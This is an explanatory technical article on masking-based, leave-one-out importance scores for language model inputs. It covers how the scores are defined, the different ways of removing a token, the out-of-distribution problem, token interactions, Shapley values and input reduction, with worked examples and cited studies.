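# Masking-based importance scores for language model inputs, and their gradient approximations

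## What is a masking-based importance score?

A masking-based importance score is a number that measures how much one part of a language model's input affects a chosen output. To compute it, a researcher runs the model on the complete input, runs it again with that part hidden, and compares the two results. If hiding a name in the prompt makes the model's answer far less probable, the name gets a high score. If little changes, its score is close to zero. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses for these scores: crediting the sources behind an answer, finding context that a user can cut, and detecting some poisoning attacks, in which someone plants misleading text for the model to read.

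Measuring the scores directly takes one model run for each part of the input, so long prompts need many runs. Researchers therefore often estimate all the scores at once from gradients, which are also computed when these models are trained. Whether the estimates match the direct measurements is a separate question from whether either identifies the text that a model relies on.

### From text to probabilities

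A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. It looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers learned in training, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it computes one number, an output logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each exponential by their sum. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of this process, from input to probabilities.

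Tokens influence one another inside the layers, through attention. At each position the model derives three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The scaled dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives an attention logit, which measures how well the two match. A softmax turns the attention logits into attention weights, and the position then takes in the average of the values under those weights. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the operation compactly as

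Z = QKᵀ / √d,  A = softmax(Z),  O = AV

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key, Z holds the attention logits, A the attention weights and O the result. Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, and each of them is a head.

Suppose the correct next token is y. The cross-entropy loss is then −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to y. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.61. In training, a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back towards the input to compute the gradient, which gives, for every number in the computation, the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly. These rates exist for embeddings and attention weights as well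 as for the model's parameters, which makes them appealing for scoring tokens. However, they describe the effect of slight changes, and hiding a token is a large change.

### The leave-one-out score

Write x for the full input, x∖i for the same input with token i masked, and L for the loss on a chosen output. The leave-one-out (LOO) score of token i is

s(i) = L(x∖i) − L(x)

The score is positive when masking the token raises the loss, which means the token helped. "Masking" covers several operations, such as deleting the token, replacing it with another or blocking attention to it, and the score depends on which one is used.

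When the output is a fixed response r, the loss is −log p(r | x), and the definition becomes a drop in log-probability:

s(i) = log p(r | x) − log p(r | x∖i)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this form to score sentences and paragraphs in a model's context. The log-probability of a response with several tokens is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it. In both runs, the model computes the probability of the original response and doesn't generate a new one. A high score therefore means that masking made the original response less likely, but it doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

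In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "Anna lives in Lisbon. Her brother lives in Oslo. The city where Anna lives is", and each word counts as one token. The model gives the correct answer, "Lisbon", a probability of 0.80, so the loss is 0.22. Masking "Lisbon" in the passage lowers the probability to 0.10 and raises the loss to 2.30, so its score is 2.08 nats. Masking the distractor "Oslo" raises the probability to 0.90 and lowers the loss to 0.11, so its score is −0.12.

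Because the scale is logarithmic, the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. A fall from 0.80 to 0.10 and a fall from 0.008 to 0.001 are both eightfold, so both give a score of 2.08 nats. The second fall is less than one percentage point, though, and the model would hardly ever have given that answer even before masking.

The score can also depend on the length of the response. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which scores the steps of an AI agent's work, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, as do Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* The average makes long and short responses comparable, but it can hide an effect on a few tokens. If masking a word lowers the log-probability of one token by 2.08 nats in a 200-token response and doesn't change the others, the average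 falls by about 0.01 nats per token. Jiang and colleagues examine only prompt words that shift the average by at least 0.1, so they would miss this word even if the affected token were the number the user asked for.

The LOO score has the advantage of depending only on the model's inputs and outputs. You et al. illustrate this with the product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Setting any input to zero reduces the product to zero, so each input scores 24, however the multiplications are grouped. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes shares of the output backwards through the network, gives different results for different groupings. The example also shows that LOO scores should not be read as shares of the output, because the three scores add up to 72, three times the output.

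### What the sign means

A negative score means that the model does better on the target without the token. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found negative scores useful for finding errors. They erased words one at a time from film reviews and measured the effect on the correct sentiment label. Their model was a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence in both directions. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is labeled strongly positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82. In a negative review containing "i should be enjoying this", "enjoying" scored −0.81. Both words usually signal a sentiment that the sentence around them reverses or withholds, and the negative scores showed where the network failed to account for this.

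A token with a negative score isn't necessarily noise. The model would need "Oslo" in the invented prompt if the question were about Anna's brother.

Some researchers, such as Jiang and colleagues, take the absolute value of the change in average log-probability, reasoning that a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the word. This is reasonable if the goal is only to detect dependence, but it treats opposite effects as the same. Suppose that masking "where" in the invented prompt lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.71, for a score of +0.12. "Where" then has the same absolute score as "Oslo", although "where" supports the answer and "Oslo" draws the model away from it.

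*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) loses the information differently, by setting negative LOO scores to zero and converting the rest into fractions of their total. "Oslo" would then get the same score as words that have no effect. The loss may do little harm in that work, which aims to decide whether a passage supports a response or the model already knew the content. But a developer looking for the text that misled a model would lose the most useful scores.

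### Choosing the target

The target is the quantity whose change the score measures. Two targets can give the same token opposite scores, so the choice of target matters. Liaw and colleagues make this choice explicit by defining their method for any fixed "measurement function" that turns a prompt into a single number.

The loss on the correct answer and the log-probability of the model's own response coincide as targets when the model is right. Suppose the model had answered "Oslo" instead of "Lisbon". Hiding the word "Oslo" in the passage makes "Lisbon" more probable and the model's response less probable, so the word scores below zero when the target is the correct answer and well above zero when the target is the model's response. Both scores are right, since the negative one shows that the word hurt accuracy and the positive one shows that it helped produce the mistake. In ordinary use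 nobody has a list of correct answers, so the model's own response is often the only target available.

A researcher can also compare the whole distribution over next tokens before and after masking. Jiang and colleagues do this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. This measure doesn't require a correct answer, but it also picks up probability shifts among tokens unrelated to the word the model wrote, so they also test whether the most probable token changes. In their example, the model gives "complete" a probability of 14.4%. Removing the word "and" from the context lowers this to 8.5%, while "significant" stays at 12.1% and becomes the most probable token.

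That removal lowers the log-probability of "complete" by only about 0.53 nats. It changes the top choice because another token was a close second. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.55 would be larger, at 0.59 nats, but would leave the top choice unchanged. Counting flips therefore picks out tokens that matter when the model was nearly undecided, whereas the change in log-probability also captures effects when the top token has a large lead.

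Scores based on raw output logits have a different problem. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if masking a token lowers every logit in the vocabulary by 1, the probabilities and the model's behaviour stay the same. The score on the raw logit of "Lisbon" would still be 1, because a raw logit also reflects changes that affect all candidates equally.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, aim at that choice directly. They score a token by its effect on one candidate, the target word, relative to its effect on another, the foil. With q for the model's output on a candidate, t for the target word and f for the foil, their contrastive erasure score is

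s*(i) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x∖i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x∖i)]

If q is a log-probability, the score is the LOO score for the target word minus the LOO score for the foil. Raw logits give the same result, because the normalising sum in the softmax is common to both candidates and cancels. The invented prompt shows what the subtraction does:

| Masked word | Probability of "Lisbon" | Probability of "Oslo" | LOO score for "Lisbon" | Contrastive score, "Lisbon" over "Oslo" |
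|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.15 | | |
| "city" | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| "Anna" (last sentence) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.99 |

The plain LOO score is the same for "city" and "Anna", but the two words affect the prediction differently. Including "city" only makes city names more likely, so both names are half as probable without it, while "Anna" determines which city the model predicts.

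In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient-based scores tend to highlight the last word, "from", which mainly determines the grammatical form of the next word. An explanation of why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and an explanation of why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

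They tested the idea on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar, so each pair supplies a target word and a foil. In one pair, the target is "themselves", the foil is "herself", and the deciding evidence is the earlier word "teenagers". Across twelve grammatical patterns and two models, the contrastive versions of three scoring methods generally matched such evidence better than the plain versions, which did not always beat random scores. The test measures agreement with a grammarian's view of what should matter, but a model could reach the right form in some other way.

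In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence and two candidate words and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with plain erasure scores and 64.6% with contrastive ones. They rated the plain scores useful in 46.5% of cases and the contrastive ones in 64.9%, a much larger gain than the one in accuracy.

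Some questions can't be answered with any target based on likelihood, including which passage a model drew a claim from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether LOO scores could identify that passage. Across six models, the scores' AUROC was between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the model could have taken the claim from another passage or from memory, removing the true source barely lowers the claim's likelihood. The score still correctly measures how much the passage adds to that likelihood.

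### Where the idea came from

The practice is older than today's language models. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed explaining any classifier's predictions by varying one input feature at a time. They defined a feature's contribution as the original prediction minus the average prediction over other values of that feature.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a similar test to find out whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball remained in view the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most important region depended on which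 target was measured. The strongest feature map in one of the network's upper layers responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

Two 2016 papers applied the method to text. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, removed a word from a sentence and measured how much the network's final summary vector changed. Their omission score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the vectors for the two sentences, such as "the black dog is running" and "the dog is running". The score is computed without a loss or a correct answer, and it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word helped. They applied it to a network with two pathways, one trained to predict an image from its caption and the other to predict the next word. Nouns had the highest scores in the image pathway.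 Scores in the next-word pathway were spread more evenly and were relatively higher for prepositions and determiners.

Li and colleagues measured how erasure changes the log-likelihood of the correct label, which makes their measure the closest precursor of the LOO score. They erased whole words, single dimensions of word vectors, and hidden units. Their score divides the change in loss by the original loss, so the invented 2.08 nats for "Lisbon" would become about 9.3. Since a loss cannot fall below zero, this relative score cannot fall below −1, so "bonehead" at −0.82 is near the limit. The order of subtraction in their printed formula would make helpful words negative, but their tables show helpful words as positive.

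Usage still varies. Liaw and colleagues use "LOO value" for the output without the token. Subtracting this value from the output on the full prompt gives the score defined above.

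## What counts as removing a token?

A language model computes something at every position it receives, so a researcher has to decide what leaving a token out means before calculating an LOO score. The same word can get very different scores depending on this choice.

For example, a model might process the sentence "The film was not very good" from left to right, with each word as one token, and use its state at the last word, "good", to predict whether the review is negative. The word to score is "not", in position 4.

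| Operation | Content of position 4 | Positions of "very" and "good" | Which later words can read from "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | "not" | 5 and 6 | both, in every layer |
| deletion | "very" | 4 and 5 | neither |
| substitution | another token | 5 and 6 | neither, but both can read from the substitute |
| zeroed embedding | a vector of zeros | 5 and 6 | neither, but both can read from position 4 |
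| attention mask in every layer | "not" | 5 and 6 | neither |
| blocking "good" from reading "not" in some layers | "not" | 5 and 6 | "very" in every layer, "good" in the remaining layers |

### What the model receives

Deleting "not" leaves "The film was very good", a fluent and positive review with no sign that a word is missing. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the original sentence and 0.05 for the shortened one. The score of "not" is then 2.89 nats. This correctly measures the difference between the two sentences, but a reader who saw the sentence with a gap in it would be unsure of the verdict, whereas the model assigns a high probability to the wrong one. Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier. In models that encode only the distances between tokens, this changes only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of the gap.

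Substitution keeps all six positions but replaces the fourth token with another, such as a mask, padding or end-of-text token. Later positions can attend to the substitute as they would to any word, so the score depends on what the model has learned about it. Developers commonly use end-of-text tokens to separate unrelated documents in training data, so with one after "The film was", the model may treat "very good" as the start of a different text. Padding tokens extend short inputs so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. An attention mask normally hides them, so the model may never have been trained on text with a visible padding token in the middle of a sentence.

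Zeroing the embedding leaves the position active, although it seems closer to real absence. In a model without bias terms, the query, key and value at position 4 are all zero in the first layer. The zero key produces an attention logit of 0, and because e⁰ = 1, later positions still give it some weight. It gets the largest weight if their other logits are all negative. The zero value then dilutes the average that these positions take in. The zero query gives every key the same logit, so position 4 takes in an even average of the values at positions 1 to 4. From the second layer onwards, it therefore holds a blend of the earlier words, which the positions of "very" and "good" can attend to.

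An attention mask stops other positions from attending to position 4 by setting their attention logits for it to minus infinity in every head of every layer. The softmax then gives position 4 zero weight and distributes all the weight among the remaining positions. The model still computes states for "not", but they cannot affect the prediction, which depends only on the other five words. The result differs from deletion only in the gap between positions 3 and 5, which disappears if the software numbers positions by counting visible tokens. Attention masking therefore shares deletion's main weakness in this example, since the visible words still form a positive review. It also can't hide the last word, because the prediction comes from that word's own position.

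Researchers can also block only some attention edges, where an edge is one position reading from one other position in one head of one layer. Suppose they stop "good" from reading "not" in layers 10 to 15 of a 30-layer model. "Good" can still read "not" in layers 1 to 9 and again from layer 16. Even if they block this in all 30 layers, information from "not" can reach "good" indirectly, because "very" reads from "not" and "good" reads from "very". A small change in loss therefore shows that the model could do without the blocked edges, but it may still have needed the word itself. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, use edge blocking on models that solve grid puzzles, and treat the results as exploratory evidence, not as causal explanations.

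### The out-of-distribution problem

Most of these operations can produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. If the loss rises on such an input, the cause may be the input's strangeness rather than the missing information.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, show how the choice of replacement token affects the score, using the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gives it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, while replacing it with the word "a" lowers it only to 0.977. The comma can hardly carry much sentiment, so most of the larger drop probably comes from the padding token itself. Kim and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which inflates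 the scores of unimportant tokens.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that there is a problem but find the usual account of it too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the token caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

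Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect how the model learned from data to treat a word as evidence, but scores on unfamiliar inputs also reflect other factors. The training data does little to determine the prediction on such an input, so the prediction, and therefore the score, depends more heavily on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and technical settings.

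Their example is a sentiment classifier made by taking BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and training it further on a dictionary of single words with sentiment labels. Masking the only word in an input leaves a lone mask token, so the masked prediction is the same for every word in the dictionary. The training data has no label for that input. Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the lone mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. "Excellent" then scores 0.64 nats in the first run and 0.05 in the second.

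To address this, Hase and colleagues propose training models on masked inputs. For every training input, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and hides the rest. Across six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but made the models much more robust to masked inputs. They also compared five ways of hiding tokens in models without this extra training: deletion, zeroed embeddings, a special token, an average over replacement words, and the attention mask. Some produced inputs closer to the training data than others, but the extra training helped far more than the choice of method.

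That result is useful for someone about to train a classifier. It doesn't help much with a finished model, because the extra training produces a different model, and by Hase and colleagues' own argument, the new model's scores describe the new model, not the original. The masked copies also lack at least half of their tokens, whereas an LOO input lacks only one, so the classifier has to interpolate between complete and heavily masked inputs.

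### Replacing a word with plausible alternatives

Another approach is to avoid strange inputs by filling the gap with words that could plausibly stand there. One replacement would make the score depend on an arbitrary choice, so Kim and colleagues average over many. They call the method input marginalization. For an output y and a masked position i, they compute

p(y | x∖i) = Σ_w p(w | x∖i) · p(y | x with w in position i)

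where the sum runs over the vocabulary. BERT supplies the first factor, the probability of each word w given the rest of the sentence. The classifier under study supplies the second. Kim and colleagues then take the difference in log-odds, log₂[p/(1 − p)], between the original prediction and this average, but the average works equally well in the LOO score.

In the film sentence, suppose BERT predicts "actually" in the fourth position with probability 0.5, "not" with 0.3 and "also" with 0.2. The classifier's probability of "negative" is 0.90 with "not" and 0.05 with either of the others. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.305, which gives "not" a score of 1.08 nats, compared with 2.89 under deletion.

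Input marginalization counts the original word as one of its own alternatives, so predictable words tend to get low scores. Suppose an earlier sentence makes "not" so likely that BERT gives it a probability of 0.9, and the classifier's three probabilities are as before. The average rises to 0.815 and the score falls to 0.10 nats, even though the classifier may depend on "not" just as much. The score measures what a word adds over its likely alternatives, and a word that the context already implies adds little.

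This comparison with alternatives can also change the sign of a score. In a review that the classifier correctly labeled negative, "bit" came before "disappointing". Input marginalization gave "bit" a negative score for that label because BERT's alternatives include stronger words such as "very", and "bit" softens the criticism by comparison. Replacing "bit" with a padding token didn't reveal this effect.

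Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization mainly on SST-2, a set of film reviews with human sentiment labels for individual words. Across 500 explanations, words labeled neutral had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 when they were replaced with a padding token. (The paper calls the padding version "zero erasure" because padding is token number 0 in BERT's vocabulary, but it is different from setting an embedding to zeros.) Among the ten highest-scoring tokens of a sentence, input marginalization recovered 72% of the words labeled positive, and padding recovered 64%. These figures measure agreement with human judgments of sentiment, which a classifier might not share.

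A further test uses no human labels. Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens of 700 reviews one after another, up to 20% of each review, and recorded how quickly the classifier's probability fell. A smaller area under this curve means that the highest-scoring tokens had more influence on the classifier. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for scores from an unknown-word token and 0.528 for scores from padding. The gap is modest, and the test may favour input marginalization, because both draw replacement words from BERT.

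The method takes a lot of computation because BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries and each candidate needs its own run of the classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining probabilities. The scores also depend on the probabilities that a second model assigns to the candidates. Harbecke and Alt (2020) had combined masking with a language model earlier that year, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*.

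### Do language models have a learned state of absence?

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. Their training text normally contains no mask tokens, and researchers disagree about whether replacing a word can still hide it from such a model.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, study how combinations of words affect the answers of 50 open models. They run each model on a question once for every possible combination of masked words. For example, they replace "green" with a mask token in "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. They state that this cancels the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

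Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the opposite view. They argue that a masking-based score is valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs like those used to compute it. Otherwise the model has no learned representation of "no information at this position", and its output on the masked input is an extrapolation. They conclude that autoregressive models lack this representation, since these models never learned to treat zeroed embeddings or padding tokens as missing information.

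Their alternative is a masked diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masks. In training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, and the model learns to predict the originals. It therefore learns to treat the mask token as a sign that a word is unknown. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, a model of this kind, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also argue from the training objective and don't measure how wrong the scores for autoregressive models are.

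Details in Qin and colleagues' appendix nonetheless support it. Their "mask token" is a stand-in that varies by model. They use the unknown-word token where a model has a suitable one, as in Llama 2 and Mistral, and a padding token elsewhere. In many of the Qwen models, the padding token is also the end-of-text token. Llama 3 gets a reserved token. None of the models learned to read its stand-in as a missing word. The choice could even affect their comparison of model sizes, because the Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters get the end-of-text token, while those with 8 and 14 billion get a padding token meant for images. Since Qin and colleagues compare differently worded prompts under the same stand-in, some of the distortion may cancel within each model, but they don't test whether it does.

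A model pretrained with mask tokens may handle them less well after fine-tuning without them. BERT was pretrained to fill in masks, but Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison because it did not appear when they fine-tuned their classifiers on sentiment.

Training a model with mask tokens doesn't make them neutral, either. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) added mask tokens to the end of prompts for masked diffusion models. They left every word of the prompt in place, so missing information can't explain any change in the answers. Each prompt contained 10 examples of a simple rule, such as choosing the adjective from three words, mixed with 40 irrelevant examples. The researchers took the model's prediction at the first mask as its answer and ignored its predictions at the others.

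The extra masks lowered LLaDA-8B's accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the instruction-tuned version. Repeated full stops in their place lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, so the drop was mostly specific to mask tokens. It generally grew with the number of irrelevant examples. Dream-7B, built from an autoregressive model, lost only 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and full stops had a similar effect on it.

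Piskorz and colleagues also measured how sensitive the answer was to slight changes in each token's embedding. In the base version of LLaDA, the average normalised gradient was 0.234 for the extra masks and 0.005 for the other tokens. The base version of Dream had a higher average for the masks, 0.282, but its accuracy fell much less than LLaDA's, so a large gradient did not reliably mean a large effect on performance.

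Unlike these experiments, LOO scoring replaces one word with one mask, so the results don't show that a single mask distorts a score. The risk is greater when a researcher masks every token in a long passage, because the model then receives a hundred or more masks. Further training that rewarded LLaDA for giving the same answer regardless of the number of masks largely restored its accuracy. The effect therefore comes from how developers train these models, and they can reduce it.

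### Choosing an operation

Deletion is the natural choice for finding which parts of a prompt can be cut, because the model will later receive exactly the shortened text. If that text reads unnaturally, the measurement should include the effect on the model. Deletion also works better for whole sentences and passages than for single words, because the remaining text is more likely to be fluent.

Masking attention to a token in every layer is usually the better way to test whether a prediction depends on that token while everything else stays in place. It adds no foreign token and keeps the other positions fixed. The remaining words may still mean something different, as when "not" is masked, so it helps to read them before interpreting the score.

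Replacement words suit questions about the choice of a particular word. Averaging over plausible alternatives shows what "not" contributes beyond what the context suggests. A single chosen alternative gives a sharper contrast. Changing "Lisbon" to "Madrid" in the earlier example about Anna would test whether the answer changes to match the city in the passage. Blocking selected edges suits questions about the path information takes through the model, and it makes most sense once another operation has shown that the token matters.

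A mask token is a reasonable substitute for models trained with it at the relevant stage, including masked diffusion models and classifiers given the extra training of Hase and colleagues. For other models, or when the substitute is a zeroed embedding, a padding token or an end-of-text token, a researcher should first check how much the substitute disturbs the model by itself. One way, following the design of Piskorz and colleagues, is to insert the substitute next to a word without removing anything and measure the loss. If the insertion alone raises the loss by 0.5 nats, a score of 0.6 for a real word is weak evidence that the word mattered to the prediction.

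## When does masking one token at a time mislead?

Even an exact leave-one-out (LOO) score, computed with a mask that has no side effects, can misrepresent a token's role because tokens interact. If two tokens carry the same information, masking only one changes the output little. Masking either token removes the whole effect if the two affect the output only in combination.

Two toy functions of two tokens, A and B, show both problems. Let the benefit v be how much the visible tokens lower the loss compared with masking both. In the OR case, v is 1 if at least one token is visible. In the AND case, v is 1 only if both are visible.

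| Visible tokens | Benefit in the OR case | Benefit in the AND case |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| only A | 1 | 0 |
| only B | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The LOO score of A is v(A, B) − v(B). In the OR case this is 1 − 1 = 0, and B also scores 0, although masking both tokens raises the loss by 1. In the AND case each token scores 1 − 0 = 1. The scores add up to 2, but masking both tokens raises the loss by only 1.

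The discrepancy equals the interaction between the two tokens:

I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

LOO(A) + LOO(B) = [v(A, B) − v(neither)] + I(A, B)

The interaction is −1 in the OR case and +1 in the AND case. The two scores add up to the joint effect only when the interaction is zero.

### Redundancy and joint necessity in text

The OR case arises when a prompt contains the same fact twice. Suppose the earlier prompt about Anna mentions twice that she lives in Lisbon, and the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.85 with both mentions, 0.80 with either one and 0.10 with neither. Each mention then scores 0.06 nats, while masking both together gives a score of 2.14 nats. Attention can contribute to this, because the softmax may shift weight from the masked mention to the remaining one, an effect called attention self-repair.

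Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long PDF documents. In their main test sample, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the location marked as the evidence, as when a sentence restates a value from a chart. A language model labeled the copies, and human reviewers found that it had missed some, so the true rate may be closer to a third.

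They then gave four models six-page inputs that contained a copy of the evidence, and covered the evidence with grey boxes or, for a text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, kept 86% of its correct answers when only the marked location was masked, and 31% when every known copy was. Across the four models, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct under the single mask but became wrong once every copy was hidden. Random masks of the same area changed only 4–10% of answers. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), but the effect was large in all four models.

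Negation is closer to the AND case. Take a shorter version of the earlier film review, "The film was not good", again with invented probabilities:

| Visible words | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.90 |
| only "good" | 0.05 |
| only "not" | 0.60 |
| neither | 0.50 |

"Not" scores 2.89 nats, as it did under deletion, and "good" scores 0.41, for a total of 3.30. Masking both together scores only 0.59, because "good" is no longer there to make the review look positive.

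Masking one token at a time can overstate or understate the importance of a name, because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split the name into several pieces. If the model has to copy the name exactly, it may need every piece, and each piece can then score as high as the whole name should. If the model can recognise the name with any one piece missing, every piece may score close to zero. Scores are also hard to compare between models that split text differently. Qin and colleagues mask whole words for this reason, noting that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token.

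### Shapley values

A common remedy comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who produce it together. Applied to a prompt, the rule starts with every token masked and reveals them one at a time. It records how much each token adds when it appears, then averages this amount over all possible orders. For n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

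φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of tokens that doesn't contain i, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Two tokens can be added in only two orders. In the OR case, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In the AND case, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. A's Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives one half in both cases. B's value is the same, so the two values add up to the joint effect of 1.

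*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides the credit for a summary among its source documents, which are the players in the game. It notes that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The values add up to the total, players that contribute equally get equal values, a player that never adds anything gets zero, and a player's value in two games combined is the sum of its values in each (additivity).

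The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of tokens. For a 20-token prompt, that takes 2²⁰, or about a million, runs, whereas LOO scoring takes 21. Researchers therefore usually sample some of the orders. On average, half of the tokens are still missing, so the inputs are much less natural than those with a single mask.

Shapley values also don't distinguish between the two toy cases. A has the same value in both, but a user who wants to shorten the prompt can safely drop A only in the OR case. The LOO score for A does differ, since it is 0 in the OR case and 1 in the AND case.

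Repetition dilutes the values further. If a prompt states a fact ten times and any one mention is enough, each mention gets a tenth of the credit and can rank below a minor detail that appears once. *Fair Document Valuation* treats this as an advantage because dilution rewards writers for original content, but it is a drawback for someone checking whether the model depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar dilution with ContextCite, which estimates scores by fitting a linear model to the effects of random masks. A marked passage with copies elsewhere scored about a third as high as a passage without copies, while all the copies together scored about as high as a unique passage.

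In the negation example, the Shapley values are 1.54 for "not" and −0.95 for "good". They correctly sum to 0.59, but "good" now has the opposite sign from its LOO score. This is because the Shapley value gives half its weight to the case where "good" is added before "not" and makes the review look positive. With "not" in place, as in the sentence the model received, "good" makes the negative label more likely. Both scores are correct, but only the LOO score measures this effect.

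### Input reduction

If low-scoring words are unimportant, removing them should leave the words that a prediction depends on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word and rescores the rest for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. To find the shortest possible input, they explored several candidate removals at each step. They estimated the scores from gradients and report that this selected the same words as exact removal.

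The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), deciding how two sentences relate (SNLI), and answering questions about an image (VQA). They shortened only the question for SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence for SNLI. The shortened inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

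Most of these fragments made little sense to people. On SQuAD, human answers scored 80.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer with the full question and 31.7 with the reduced one. On VQA, human accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. When people compared the reduced inputs with random fragments of the same length, they showed little preference on most tasks.

A LOO ranking of the full input doesn't predict which words will remain after this process, because the scores change as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step, but removing a single other word made it the least important at the next.

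All three models in this experiment date from 2017 and use LSTMs, not transformers. Feng and colleagues blamed the models' overconfidence, since nobody had trained them to be uncertain about meaningless fragments. When they trained the models further to be uncertain on reduced inputs, SQuAD questions kept an average of 4.97 words after reduction instead of 2.27, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

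Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the procedure with exact word removal on BERT and XLNet, two early transformers. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 and 2.7, and BERT was more confident on the reduced question in 85% of cases. They doubt that overconfidence fully explains this. Fragments found with one model worked better than random fragments on models trained on other datasets, and training models to be less confident on fragments slightly lowered average performance on unfamiliar datasets. The fragments may therefore carry signals that are useful to a model but mean little to a person. However, 40% of the SQuAD fragments were empty questions, so in those cases the model could produce its answer from the passage alone.

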